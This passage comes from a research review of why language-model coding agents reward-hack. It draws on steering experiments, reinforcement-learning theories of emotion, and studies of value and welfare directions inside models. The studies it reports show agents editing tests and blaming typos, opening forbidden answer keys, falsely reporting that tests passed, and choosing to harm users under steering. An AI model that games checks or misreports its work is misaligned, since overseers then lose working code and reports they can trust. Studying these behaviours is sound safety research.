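Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues next steered Qwen on a task where it normally cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction at α = −0.25 cut this to 39%. On another task, where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the direction raised the rate to 75% at α = 0.125 and 87% at α = 0.25.

For comparison, they subtracted several other directions at the same dose on the first task.

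| Direction subtracted at α = −0.25 | Cheating rate in Qwen |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Hard but making progress | 77% |
| Going badly, task part only | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Going badly | 39% |
| Going badly, mood part only | 33% |

Subtracting the "going badly" direction reduced cheating much more than a random push of the same size did, and more than subtracting desperation did. Nostalgia also had some effect, although it has no obvious connection to broken tests, so 14 points of the reduction could come from pushing the model towards or away from almost any emotion. When the researchers added the directions instead, "going badly" had only slightly more effect than desperation (87% against 83%).

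The bottom row comes from splitting the direction into two parts. The mood part is the portion that can be built by combining 53 emotion directions, and it most resembles desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. The task part is the remainder, which resembles the "task is impossible" direction. The mood part makes up only 34% of the direction's squared length, yet it reduced cheating about as much as the whole direction did. However, the researchers scaled each part up to full length before steering, which overstates the effect each has within the whole direction. When the whole direction is applied at a dose of 0.25, the mood part contributes a push of about 0.15 and the task part about 0.20.

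This is some of the best evidence that the emotional side of the state matters. If the direction worked only by giving the model information that honest work was failing, we'd expect the task part to produce most of the effect. The split doesn't fully separate emotion from task information, though, because emotions and situations occur together in stories, and the 53 emotion directions could also carry information about failure.

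At doses up to 0.25, steering mainly changed how long Qwen persisted. Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other. With the direction subtracted, the honest runs kept submitting fixes until they ran out of submissions, and the runs that cheated did so later, at a median of turn 62 instead of 45. With the direction added, Qwen gave up on honest fixes sooner and wrote more about frustration and failure. It still cheated in the same way, by editing the test and explaining that the test contained a typo.

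At a larger negative dose, α = −0.5, Qwen never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. Cheating disappeared because an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to cheat. This problem had already started at α = −0.375, where the cheating rate was 10%. Among the honest runs, Qwen pointed out the contradiction in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. At the largest dose, it still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs, because believing it has passed does no harm when the task is solvable.

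These results don't refute the optimization account, because suppressing the state never eliminated cheating without also damaging the model. Under the strongest suppression that left its abilities intact, Qwen still cheated in 39% of runs. When suppression was strong enough to stop the cheating, Qwen could no longer recognise failure.

### Weaker results in GPT-OSS and Gemma

The results were less convincing in the other two models. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave GPT-OSS difficult programming problems that had honest solutions, along with a forbidden function that returned the answer. The frustration-like state was as high in runs where the model failed honestly as in runs where it used the function, and the state didn't build up before the model used the function. The researchers suggest this may be because GPT-OSS issues commands almost continuously and does little reasoning between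 them.

Subtracting the "going badly" direction reduced cheating in GPT-OSS from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating. In a planned comparison with two random directions, one made no difference and the other reduced cheating to 1 run out of 146, well below the rate for the "going badly" direction, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer and solve more of the problems. By the rule the researchers had set in advance, the reduction therefore wasn't specific to the "going badly" direction. This is also a reason for caution about the Qwen result, since a single random direction can easily miss an effect like this.

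Gemma's results were closer to Qwen's. On an ImpossibleBench task, the state was already higher before the first edit in cheating runs than in honest ones. Steering in one direction raised cheating from 42% to 56%, and steering in the other lowered it to 20%. A random direction made no significant difference. Each figure comes from about 50 runs. Subtracting desperation had no effect at the smaller dose and reduced cheating to 28% at the larger one.

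Steering made no clear difference on Gemma's second task, from the CheatBench benchmark. The agent had to write a business document, and a reviewer kept rejecting its drafts while showing it the path to a competitor's version. Gemma copied or adapted that version in 35% of normal runs, 32% with the direction subtracted and 43% with it added. Differences that small could be chance. The instructions never clearly banned using the competitor's file, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state affects cheating only when a model knows it is breaking a rule. A simpler possibility is that the state had little time to build up, since most of the agents that opened the file did so after at most one rejection.

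### Rejection and rule-breaking in Gemma 3

In the steering experiments, researchers directly changed the model's frustration-like state. Jhaveri and colleagues asked whether ordinary rejection could raise that state and lead to rule-breaking in an older model, Gemma 3 27B.

In some conversations, Gemma was given impossible puzzles and told after every answer to think harder. In others, its replies to everyday requests were rejected, or another model dismissed its work and kept changing the requirements. Each conversation had a matched version without the rejection. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10.

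| Conversation | Rejections | Frustration score | Score in matched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Everyday requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| Shifting demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |

Rejection raised the score in all three, and frustration fell to almost nothing when the conversation moved on to an unrelated question. But the measures didn't agree very well. The researchers also used probes, which measure frustration and desperation along directions in the model's activations, much as p does. On the impossible puzzles, where the replies sounded most frustrated, the frustration probe's reading didn't rise significantly. Jhaveri and colleagues think there is a family of related states rather than a single one.

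They then used 72 new scenarios to test whether rejection led to misbehaviour. After up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, Gemma could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with something false or quit. Only the first two are cheating. Gemma misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections. Nearly all the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. In one case the model wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now read the key.

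After adjusting for the number of rejections, a reading one standard deviation higher on either the frustration or the desperation probe went with about 1.3 times the odds of misbehaviour, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. Claude's frustration score for the text had no such relationship with misbehaviour, so the activations contained something that the wording didn't. However, the researchers chose some of the controls after seeing data, and the analysis doesn't account for how far into a neutral conversation the opportunity to misbehave came.

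When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma 3 towards desperation, misbehaviour fell slightly, from 45% to 41%. Steering in a random direction with the same strength lowered it by the same amount. If desperation caused the rule-breaking, we'd expect steering towards it to increase misbehaviour. They used only small steering strengths and regard this as weak evidence against a causal role, but they are left with a correlation and no steering result to show that it is causal.

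They also tried to reduce the frustration by training one version of Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated in a calm tone, and 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a planted mistake. This reduced the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points on the ten-point scale. Neutral narration worked about as well, so the calm tone didn't seem to cause the reduction.

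The researchers gave the original model and the trained versions the same conversation histories, written by the original model, so a version that merely wrote more calmly could not benefit from its own calmer earlier replies. Every trained version had lower probe readings than the original and misbehaved less. The misbehaviour rate was 18.5 points lower for the calm version and 16.3 points lower for the neutral version.

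This does not show that reducing frustration reduces cheating, because these versions also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, where there was little frustration to reduce. Rejection still increased their misbehaviour about as much as it did in the original model. The training had made them better behaved in general, possibly for reasons unrelated to frustration.

Two other kinds of training did reduce the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection. Giving Gemma a cheerful character reduced it by 12.5 points, and training on documents that described failure as a normal part of long projects reduced it by 18.7. Both also made Gemma worse at detecting or fixing mistakes. The cheerful version caught 25% of the planted errors, compared with 41% for the original. As with Qwen at high doses, some of the apparent benefit may come from the model becoming less sensitive to problems.

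### When the state changes but cheating doesn't

A frustration-like state can change a lot without affecting cheating. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, 50 tasks and a command-line tool that always returned an error. Five versions of the experiment each sent the model a different message once it had failed at least five times and its output had become less certain. A sixth version sent no message.

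Cheating was close to zero in all six. One message told the model, in a personal tone, that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop if it wanted. After this message, the desperation reading was much lower than after a technical message, and the model abandoned 36% of its tasks, compared with 8% after the technical one. An impersonal version changed seven of the eight emotion readings in much the same way, but the model abandoned only 14% of the tasks.

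This null result is weaker evidence against the script account than it looks. Santana and Vico suspect that such a small model couldn't work out how to cheat, and that the explicit error message gave it less reason to look for a workaround. A broken command line also leaves an agent few ways to cheat. Cheating was already near zero, so the calming messages had little to reduce. The study does show that many failures aren't enough to make a model cheat, since the agents typically made more than 30 attempts. It also shows that two messages can produce similar readings but different behaviour.

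*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) found a similar mismatch in an even smaller model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The model worked on impossible coding tasks and then received feedback in one of eight tones, with 20 runs for each. It showed signs of a shortcut in 11 of 20 runs after the "pressure" message and in none after a calm one. But the pressure message also said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Usman counted shortcuts by searching for certain phrases, including "narrow shortcut", which the model could have copied from the message. Only three of the runs passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones.

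The messages that applied pressure without permission are more informative. Shaming the model for its earlier failure produced no signs of a shortcut in 20 runs, and neither did telling it that senior leaders were watching. An urgent message about a system failure shifted the model's activations furthest from their calm state but produced signs of a shortcut in only three runs. The "pressure" message shifted them least. Steering also gave mixed results. Pushing a 2-billion-parameter model towards pressure made it slightly more likely to choose a shortcut on multiple-choice questions, but made the 0.8-billion-parameter model slightly less likely to. The test had only four questions, so both results are weak evidence.

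### How much ordinary cheating does the state explain?

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that a model's goals alone can't explain its misbehaviour, because steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation makes it cheat far more while, they say, leaving its goals and situation unchanged. This is a good argument that something besides goals matters in a steered model. But strong steering can also change what a model believes about its situation, as it did when Qwen read failed tests as passed. Steering a model towards desperation might increase cheating by making the model more certain that honest work is hopeless.

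The bigger problem is that the doses shifted the state much more than it rises naturally. In Qwen, the state rose by about 2.3 points before a cheat, while a dose of α = 0.25 shifts it by 25 points, about ten times as much. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural variation in the state probably explains only part of natural cheating. On the task where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, a dose of α = 0.125 added 34 percentage points. If the effect were proportional, the natural rise would add about six percentage points.

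Six points could be an underestimate. The researchers steered at a single layer, while the natural state shows up across many layers, and the effect may not be proportional. The other task points to a modest role too. A dose of −0.125 is almost twice as large as the state ever was on average in the cheating runs, so it should have more than cancelled it at that layer, but Qwen still cheated 83% of the time. (A task that makes a model cheat in 97% of runs may have several sufficient causes, and removing one of them would then change little.)

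In Gemma 3, seven rejections raised the probe readings by 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations. If the link between the readings and misbehaviour were entirely causal, that rise would account for a little over half of the 15.5-point increase. This rough estimate is better treated as an upper limit, because the failed steering experiment is a reason to doubt that the link is entirely causal.

Other research suggests that strong artificial steering can have effects that natural states don't. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which steering models along a "pain" direction raised the rate at which they chose to harm the user from 0–4% of trials to 25–75%. When the conversation produced the same state naturally, the models never chose the harmful option. Williams describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues in which steering along a "preference" direction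 changed which tasks a model chose. Removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the model didn't need it to make them.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined this problem in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using simple language tasks such as translating a word into Spanish. The steering that worked was 26 times as large as the natural change in activation in one model and 77 times as large in another. Steering at the natural size had very little effect. They conclude that steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state that normally produces it. The tenfold steering in Qwen is smaller, but it may also fail to recreate the natural state.

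A comparison with random directions doesn't remove that doubt. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that directions built for a particular behaviour affected it far more than random directions of equal size, but warns that such a direction may not be the only way the model represents the behaviour. So in Qwen, the "going badly" direction clearly connects to whatever determines whether the model makes another honest attempt or edits the test, but it may be one of several things that do.

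### Did text or reward build the link?

Even if desperation causes some ordinary cheating, this doesn't settle which account is right. Sonnet 4.5 learned to represent desperation in pretraining, and it could have learned to link it to cheating then too.

Reward could also have created the link. If training taught a model to switch to shortcuts when honest attempts fail, a "desperate" or "going badly" pattern learned from stories could serve as the cue. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and warn that rewarding cheats on impossible tasks could strengthen the path from the state to the cheat. (Other researchers have found directions that track expected success, including a "value axis" and a "welfare axis", with less connection to emotion.)

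There is a little evidence that later training matters. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo-2-32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. The base version represented whether something was pleasant or unpleasant, but that representation barely influenced its choices until developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn an emotional representation from text and only later come to act on it. However, the choices had nothing to do with cheating, and this kind of training doesn't reward results on programming tasks.

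For Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, researchers collected transcripts in which the finished model had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the act. They had both the pretrained and the finished version continue from there. Cheating on tasks was among the behaviours that increased most from the pretrained to the finished version, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. In some cases the researchers could trace the change to training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

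This favours the optimization account, with some reservations. Because the transcripts came from occasions when the finished model misbehaved, the comparison was likely to make the finished model look worse. That bias can't fully explain the result, because deception and destructive actions would then have increased as well. Anthropic also cautions that it is hard to say how a pretrained model would naturally behave in the middle of a long coding session. The pretrained version sometimes misbehaved too when it continued these transcripts, though the transcripts themselves may have encouraged it.

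None of these studies tested steering on an impossible programming task with a model that had only been pretrained. Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.6, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 had all been through their developers' later training before researchers steered them toward or away from desperation, so the results can't separate the effects of pretraining text from the effects of rewards in later training.

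## Are emotion and optimization really rival explanations?

The script and optimization accounts may be compatible, even though only the script account gives frustration a role in cheating. Some researchers define emotion in terms of reinforcement learning. If they are right, "the agent got frustrated" and "the agent came to expect less reward from honest work" could describe the same process.

### Emotion as a change in expected reward

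Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of whether things are going better or worse than expected. The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the reward that an agent can expect from there onward. Suppose the agent acts, receives a reward r and ends up in a new situation s′. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and if it is negative, they went worse. A learning agent then moves V(s) part of the way towards what actually happened, so the same outcome surprises it less next time.

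Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, argues that all emotions are manifestations of temporal difference error. Joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are the errors that come from imagining a future event. In his example, his six-year-old son looks into a ravine while his wife holds on to the boy. She is afraid because she can imagine him falling, and each time she does, her estimate of how good her situation is drops sharply. The boy doesn't look ahead, so he isn't afraid. Someone who has already taken a bad outcome fully into account feels no fear either, because imagining it no longer changes their estimate.

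If distress is a prediction error, an agent can be distressed and learn from reward at the same time. But this doesn't fully support the script account, in which frustration helps to cause the cheating. "It is not the fear that drives the behavior", Broekens writes. In Broekens's view, the change in value drives it, and fear is how that change shows itself.

His full definition also requires an experience grounded in bodily sensations. A program that learns backgammon from temporal-difference errors has the signal but no body, so it would have no emotions. Neither would a language model. He also excludes moods because they outlast any single event. The "going badly" state in Qwen built up over many turns, so it is more like a mood than an emotion in his sense.

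Engineers have often built emotions of this kind into learning agents on purpose. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers that do so. The designers typically wanted to make learning more efficient or to let people see how a robot was doing. They derived the emotions from sources such as the agent's values and its knowledge of how actions change its surroundings. Moerland and colleagues point out that such emotions can persist after learning has finished. A coding agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can't learn from δ as these robots do, but it could still work out something like V from the failures in its context.

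### Mood as a running average of surprises

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, offer a theory of the longer-lasting states. They propose that mood reflects whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected. Models of this kind, as *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* explains, adjust mood m after each surprise:

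m ← m + η(δ − m)

The rate η determines how quickly mood follows events. At η = 1, mood equals the latest surprise, and at η = 0 it never changes.

In the theory, mood helps an animal learn faster. Suppose an animal finds more fruit than it expected in one tree after another. Spring has probably come, and the trees it hasn't visited will have more fruit too. A good mood makes each piece of fruit seem better than it is, so the animal's expectations rise faster than if it learned about each tree separately. The mood is useful only until the animal's expectations match the amount of fruit.

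Human evidence supports parts of this. Eldar and colleagues cite an experiment with 18,420 smartphone users, whose happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on their total winnings. In Eldar and Niv (2015), *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among participants with unstable moods, those who won the $7 later preferred the second set, and those who lost it preferred the first. Researchers still disagree about how mood adds up over time. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* presents a rival model in which early events matter more than recent surprises.

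### Which curve does the "going badly" state resemble?

The two formulas give different predictions for an agent that keeps failing. Suppose each attempt at a test is a separate one-step trial that earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Nothing follows the trial, so V(s′) is zero and a failure gives δ = −V. The agent starts with V = 0.8 and a neutral mood, and both learning rates are 0.5.

| Failures so far | Latest surprise (δ) | Value (V) | Mood (m) |
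|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Value falls and stays down. Mood gets worse and then recovers, although the test never stops failing, because by the seventh attempt the agent expects to fail. (The example leaves out the effect of mood on how outcomes seem, which would make the low mood deeper and longer.)

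The "going badly" state that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten failures. That looks more like lost value than mood, because with a learning rate of 0.2, V would lose about 90% of its starting level over ten failures. The state also stayed high at the end of Qwen's honest runs, when one more failure was unlikely to be a surprise. The match with lost value is an inference from the shapes of the curves, since the researchers weren't testing either formula.

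One reason to doubt it is that mood produces the same curve if expectations never fall. With V fixed at 0.8, mood goes to −0.4, −0.6 and −0.7 after one, two and three failures, exactly the amounts V lost in the table. Eldar and colleagues discuss people who don't lower their expectations after bad outcomes, and so keep being disappointed and stay in a low mood. An agent that begins every attempt expecting to pass could therefore look the same as one that no longer expects to pass.

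The curve also comes from a test in which Qwen read a single sentence stating how many failures had occurred. It shows how the model responds to a report of ten failures, which may differ from how its expectations change over ten real ones.

Finally, the state peaked in the turn after Qwen first edited a test. Expected reward should have been rising by then, because the edit made a pass more likely. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report that in this turn the model was reasoning about having edited files it had been told not to modify. Its readings for guilt, shame and remorse had also risen before the edit. The state therefore probably includes something besides low expected reward, perhaps a representation of breaking the rule.

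### How falling value could lead to cheating

Value learning alone can make an agent cheat after repeated failures. In Q-learning, a standard method that Moerland and colleagues describe, the agent updates the value of each action after trying it. Suppose an honest attempt starts with a value of 0.8, while editing the test has a value of 0.3 because it usually worked in training but sometimes led to a penalty. Each failure halves the value of the honest attempt, first to 0.4 and then to 0.2. An agent that always chooses the action with the higher value will try honestly twice and then edit the test.

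One person could call the fall from 0.8 to 0.2 growing frustration, and another could call it an updated estimate. Both would predict the same edit on the third attempt. They disagree only if frustration also involves something else, such as a tendency to make excuses or to react to insults that carry no information about the task.

A language model, however, contains no table of action values. GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, doesn't train the model to estimate value. If a language model has something like V, the model must have learned it in some other way. Two groups of researchers have looked for such a quantity.

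### What reward training does inside a model

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to study reward with as little emotional content as possible. They trained language models to move around a maze made of emoji, where reaching a set square earned a reward, reaching a card index earned a punishment, and reaching a receipt was neutral. The results held when the researchers changed which emoji earned the reward, so they didn't depend on the models' existing associations with set squares.

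The researchers then compared a model's activations when its moves were rewarded with those when its moves were punished. The reward and punishment directions were nearly opposite. The punishment direction resembled negative emotion concepts and made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Steering models along it in tasks unrelated to the maze made them describe themselves more negatively, keep changing course, express uncertainty and refuse harmless requests. The same axis also distinguished right from wrong answers to math questions, even among answers given with similar confidence.

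Steering with these directions worked on models that had never seen the maze, including models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that training had made use of an existing "functional welfare" axis, an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

Jhaveri and colleagues rebuilt this axis in Gemma 3 and found that rejecting the model's answers moved its activations towards the negative end, most of all when the answers were to everyday requests. They also cite a follow-up by Abdullah and colleagues, who found that the axis already contributed slightly to what a model could put into words before the maze training, and that the training increased this contribution.

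This is a problem for the strongest form of the optimization account. Reward training may not need an emotion-like step, but here it used an emotion-related direction even though the researchers had tried to remove emotion from the task. However, most of the effects remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples. Learning to favour one outcome over another may therefore be enough to engage the direction, with or without reward. The maze also offered no way to cheat, so the study doesn't connect the direction to shortcuts.

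### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something closer to V: the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goal. They started with 300 guessing games written by Claude Opus 4.6. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. The player eventually works out the rule.

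The researchers ran these games through Qwen3-8B. In the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule, they took the average activation over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The player still has to earn the point before the dash but is virtually certain to get it afterward, so the difference should reflect the rise in value.

The resulting axis also worked outside the games. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen's reading on the axis was higher when it wrote that its answer was correct, and dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering towards high value made Qwen change course less often and write shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value made it change course more often and write long, rambling comments.

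Further training could change what the model treated as being on the right track. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", using pairs of better and worse answers. The preferred word had the highest reading among the options in 21% of trials before this training, about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the researchers told some of these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models explained their code less, as they had when steered towards high value.

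An agent that had been rewarded for editing tests might similarly become more confident after making an edit, but this is speculation, because Jiang and colleagues didn't study cheating. The effect of low value on cheating is also unclear, since an agent that abandons its current approach might go back and find its mistake or open the test file. The researchers worked mainly with one small model and didn't investigate whether the axis came from pretraining or later training.

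### Is frustration just low value?

If the "going badly" state were just low expected reward, its direction should point roughly opposite to the value axis. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a value axis using the same general approach and found that its cosine similarity to their own direction was close to zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that match, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions nearly always have a similarity close to zero.

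This is evidence against treating the two as the same thing, but it isn't decisive. The researchers warn that differences in how they built the directions could explain the result. For example, the words after the dash always come later in a paragraph than the words before it, so the value axis may partly track position. There is no reason to expect the same of a direction based on stories about pianos and sourdough. The two directions could therefore measure the same quantity and still look unrelated, if each also picks up enough of something else.

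Some of these evaluations may come from the characters a model has learned to portray. Gilg and colleagues found a preference direction that affects which tasks a model chooses. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin suggests that this direction appears to be "more an effect of persona modelling than RL post-training". If so, a model could have one representation of how a task is going, shaped by training on results, and another of how its character would react to it.

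Butlin also points out that a reward arrives only after the model has responded, so it changes the weights but can't affect the processing that produced the response. Anything resembling disappointment while an agent works must therefore come from something in its context, such as a failure message, which the model processes using weights that earlier rewards helped shape.

### How it works now and how it got there

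What happens inside an agent when it cheats is a separate question from why training left it that way, though the accounts tend to confuse the two. Biologists make the same distinction. People eat sugar because it tastes good, and it tastes good because ancestors who sought out sugar were more likely to survive. Both explanations are true, and evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

Each account answers both questions at once, but the answers can be combined in other ways.

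| | Learned from text | Taught or strengthened by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating depends on a frustration-like state | The agent edits the test because desperate people in stories do such things | Failure activates the state, and training has made a shortcut the usual response to it |
| Cheating doesn't depend on the state | The agent edits the test because it has read about AI agents doing so | The agent looks for an editable test out of habit |

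The script account is the top left cell, and the optimization account is the bottom right. The steering experiments in Qwen are evidence about which row is correct, but not about which column is.

Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) is the source of the OLMo-2-32B experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model came to act on pleasant and unpleasant states only in later training. The researchers had a model describe two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. While it processed the text about one zone, they steered it in a pleasant or unpleasant direction. They then switched the steering off and asked where it would like to continue. The model tended to choose the zone it had processed under pleasant steering and avoid the one processed under unpleasant steering, even when the text was identical in every condition and only the stored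 activations differed.

In OLMo, the direction hardly changed from the pretrained model to the finished one, even as its influence on choices grew. Berg and Kaiser think the model can both have learned to associate pleasant states with preferred outputs and act on those states. They argue that we explain reinforcement in animals the same way without concluding that the animal's state doesn't matter.

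Two of their other results fit the frustration story less well. Steering the model while it processed another person's visit affected its own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits. The state therefore seems to mark the place as good or bad for anyone, which is less like a personal grievance. The last stage of OLMo's training, reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable results, also slightly reduced the state's influence on choices, even though under the optimization account, this kind of training causes cheating.

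### The combined hypothesis

The hypothesis in the top right cell of the table combines parts of both accounts. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to represent failure much as people write about it, and to sometimes follow failure with a shortcut. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then rewards the shortcuts that work, which strengthens the link between failure and cheating. This possibility underlies the warning by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues about rewarding cheating on impossible tasks.

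The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much each stage might contribute. In it, cheating spread much faster on hard tasks, where honest work passed 10% of the time, than on easy ones, where it passed 90% of the time. Suppose a model's frustration-like state is high on the hard tasks and low on the easy ones, and the model initially cheats on 1% of both. After 51 steps, it cheats on 50% of the hard tasks and 1.7% of the easy ones. Cheating is now correlated with the state, which it wasn't before training. If the model learned to respond to the state itself, steering that state would change the cheating rate, even though the model learned no such link from text.

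Now suppose that human stories made the model ten times as likely to cheat when things go badly, so without them it would have cheated on 0.1% of the hard tasks instead of 1%. It would then need 77 steps instead of 51 to reach 50%. In this simplified picture, the inherited tendency gives cheating a head start of 26 steps but makes no lasting difference. In real training, a head start can decide the outcome, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B in the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues.

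The combined hypothesis fits the available evidence better than either account alone, but partly because it is less specific. It allows an inherited state and a dependence on reward to contribute in nearly any ratio. It also covers only cheating that follows failure, so it doesn't explain o3's early search for loopholes in the chess test. It fits GPT-OSS poorly too, because the state didn't build up before that model cheated.

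The two sides still disagree about whether repeated failure leads a model to take shortcuts before training has rewarded it for results. A supporter of the optimization account can accept that the model represents failure in emotional terms but deny that this makes it cheat. The two sides also disagree about how much the emotional part matters. Reward training might have linked failure to cheating just as easily through an unemotional estimate of the chance of success. If so, the frustration in human writing affected which internal signal the model uses but had little effect on how often it cheats.

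## Does it matter that agents do not tire and have nothing to lose?

People who cut corners after repeated failure are often tired, and they usually stand to gain something by cheating. An agent doesn't tire, however many times it fails, and it gains nothing by passing the test. These differences are weaker evidence against explaining an agent's cheating in human terms than they appear, partly because psychologists aren't sure that tired people cheat more.

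### Do tired people cheat more?

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual test. One group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easier version. Both then do a second task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

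If resisting temptation draws on a limited supply of self-control, people should cheat more once they have depleted it. Some studies have found this, according to *People Cheat on Task Performance When They Feel Bored*, but the effect is hard to isolate. In one of the paper's experiments, people who copied out ten references cheated more than those who copied two. The researchers attributed this to boredom, but they acknowledge that copying ten references also takes more mental effort and may deplete self-control.

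The depletion effect has held up badly. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their analysis of published studies found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.62, meaning the groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations). That analysis covered 198 comparisons, as *Cognitive Reserve?* notes, and the effect disappeared when other researchers corrected for the tendency to publish only positive results. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, which found no effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports that a separate multi-laboratory project, Many Labs 3, also failed to find it.

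Defenders of the theory say the tasks were at fault. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the 23 laboratories used a weak version of the original exercise. In the original, people first got used to crossing out every letter "e" and then had to override the habit. The replication kept the complicated rules but skipped the step that built the habit. *Do exhausted primary school students cheat more?* cites a review that found the criticisms serious but not conclusive.

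People may not cheat from tiredness, so the fact that agents don't tire doesn't rule out their cheating as people do. The script account could still include tiredness, because in many stories an exhausted character cuts a corner. Anthropic expects models to learn a concept of fatigue from text, as they do for emotions. But assistants routinely express frustration and rarely express other human-like states outside role-play, so fatigue is less likely than frustration to be part of the script.

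### What could look like tiredness in an agent

A model's weights stay fixed during an episode, so they don't wear out. Given the same context, the model would assign the same probabilities to its next words at the thousandth step as at the first. But the context gets longer, fills up with failures, and may show that the agent is running out of room to work.

Anthropic recorded an example of the last of these in a long coding session. Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes) and reasoned that it needed to be efficient. At that point the "desperate" pattern rose and the "happy" pattern fell. A tired programmer might write something similar, but Claude was responding to a number in its context. Anthropic also found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity from one moment to the next, though the model can look back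 at earlier text in its context, which may serve the same purpose.

Agents can become worse at following instructions just because a task is long. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) had agents plan trips under rules such as a budget limit. Similar tests usually last 10 to 20 steps. When the researchers extended the task to more than 50 steps, or made the agents' tools occasionally return errors, the agents followed fewer of the rules. Jiang and Tang think that smaller models such as Qwen3-8B lost track of the rules in a long context. That would be closer to forgetting than to fading self-control, although the two would look alike from the outside.

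The timing of reward hacking can mislead in the same way. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314 of them, typically after the agent had done some legitimate work. An agent usually has to explore its surroundings before it can find a loophole, so the exploit would come partway through the run even if the agent had been willing to use it from the start. The delay therefore doesn't show that the agent started out conscientious and got worn down.

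The failures in an agent's context are the most plausible substitute for tiredness. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured a "going badly" state that rose with the number of failures but not with the number of seconds a test had taken.

### The jump at the fifth step

If agents tire, they should cheat more the longer they work. Thaman tested this in the Reward Hacking Benchmark with chains of up to seven steps, in which each step needed files from earlier steps. Models cheated rarely in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more often in chains of three or four. The rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or dipped slightly at six and seven.

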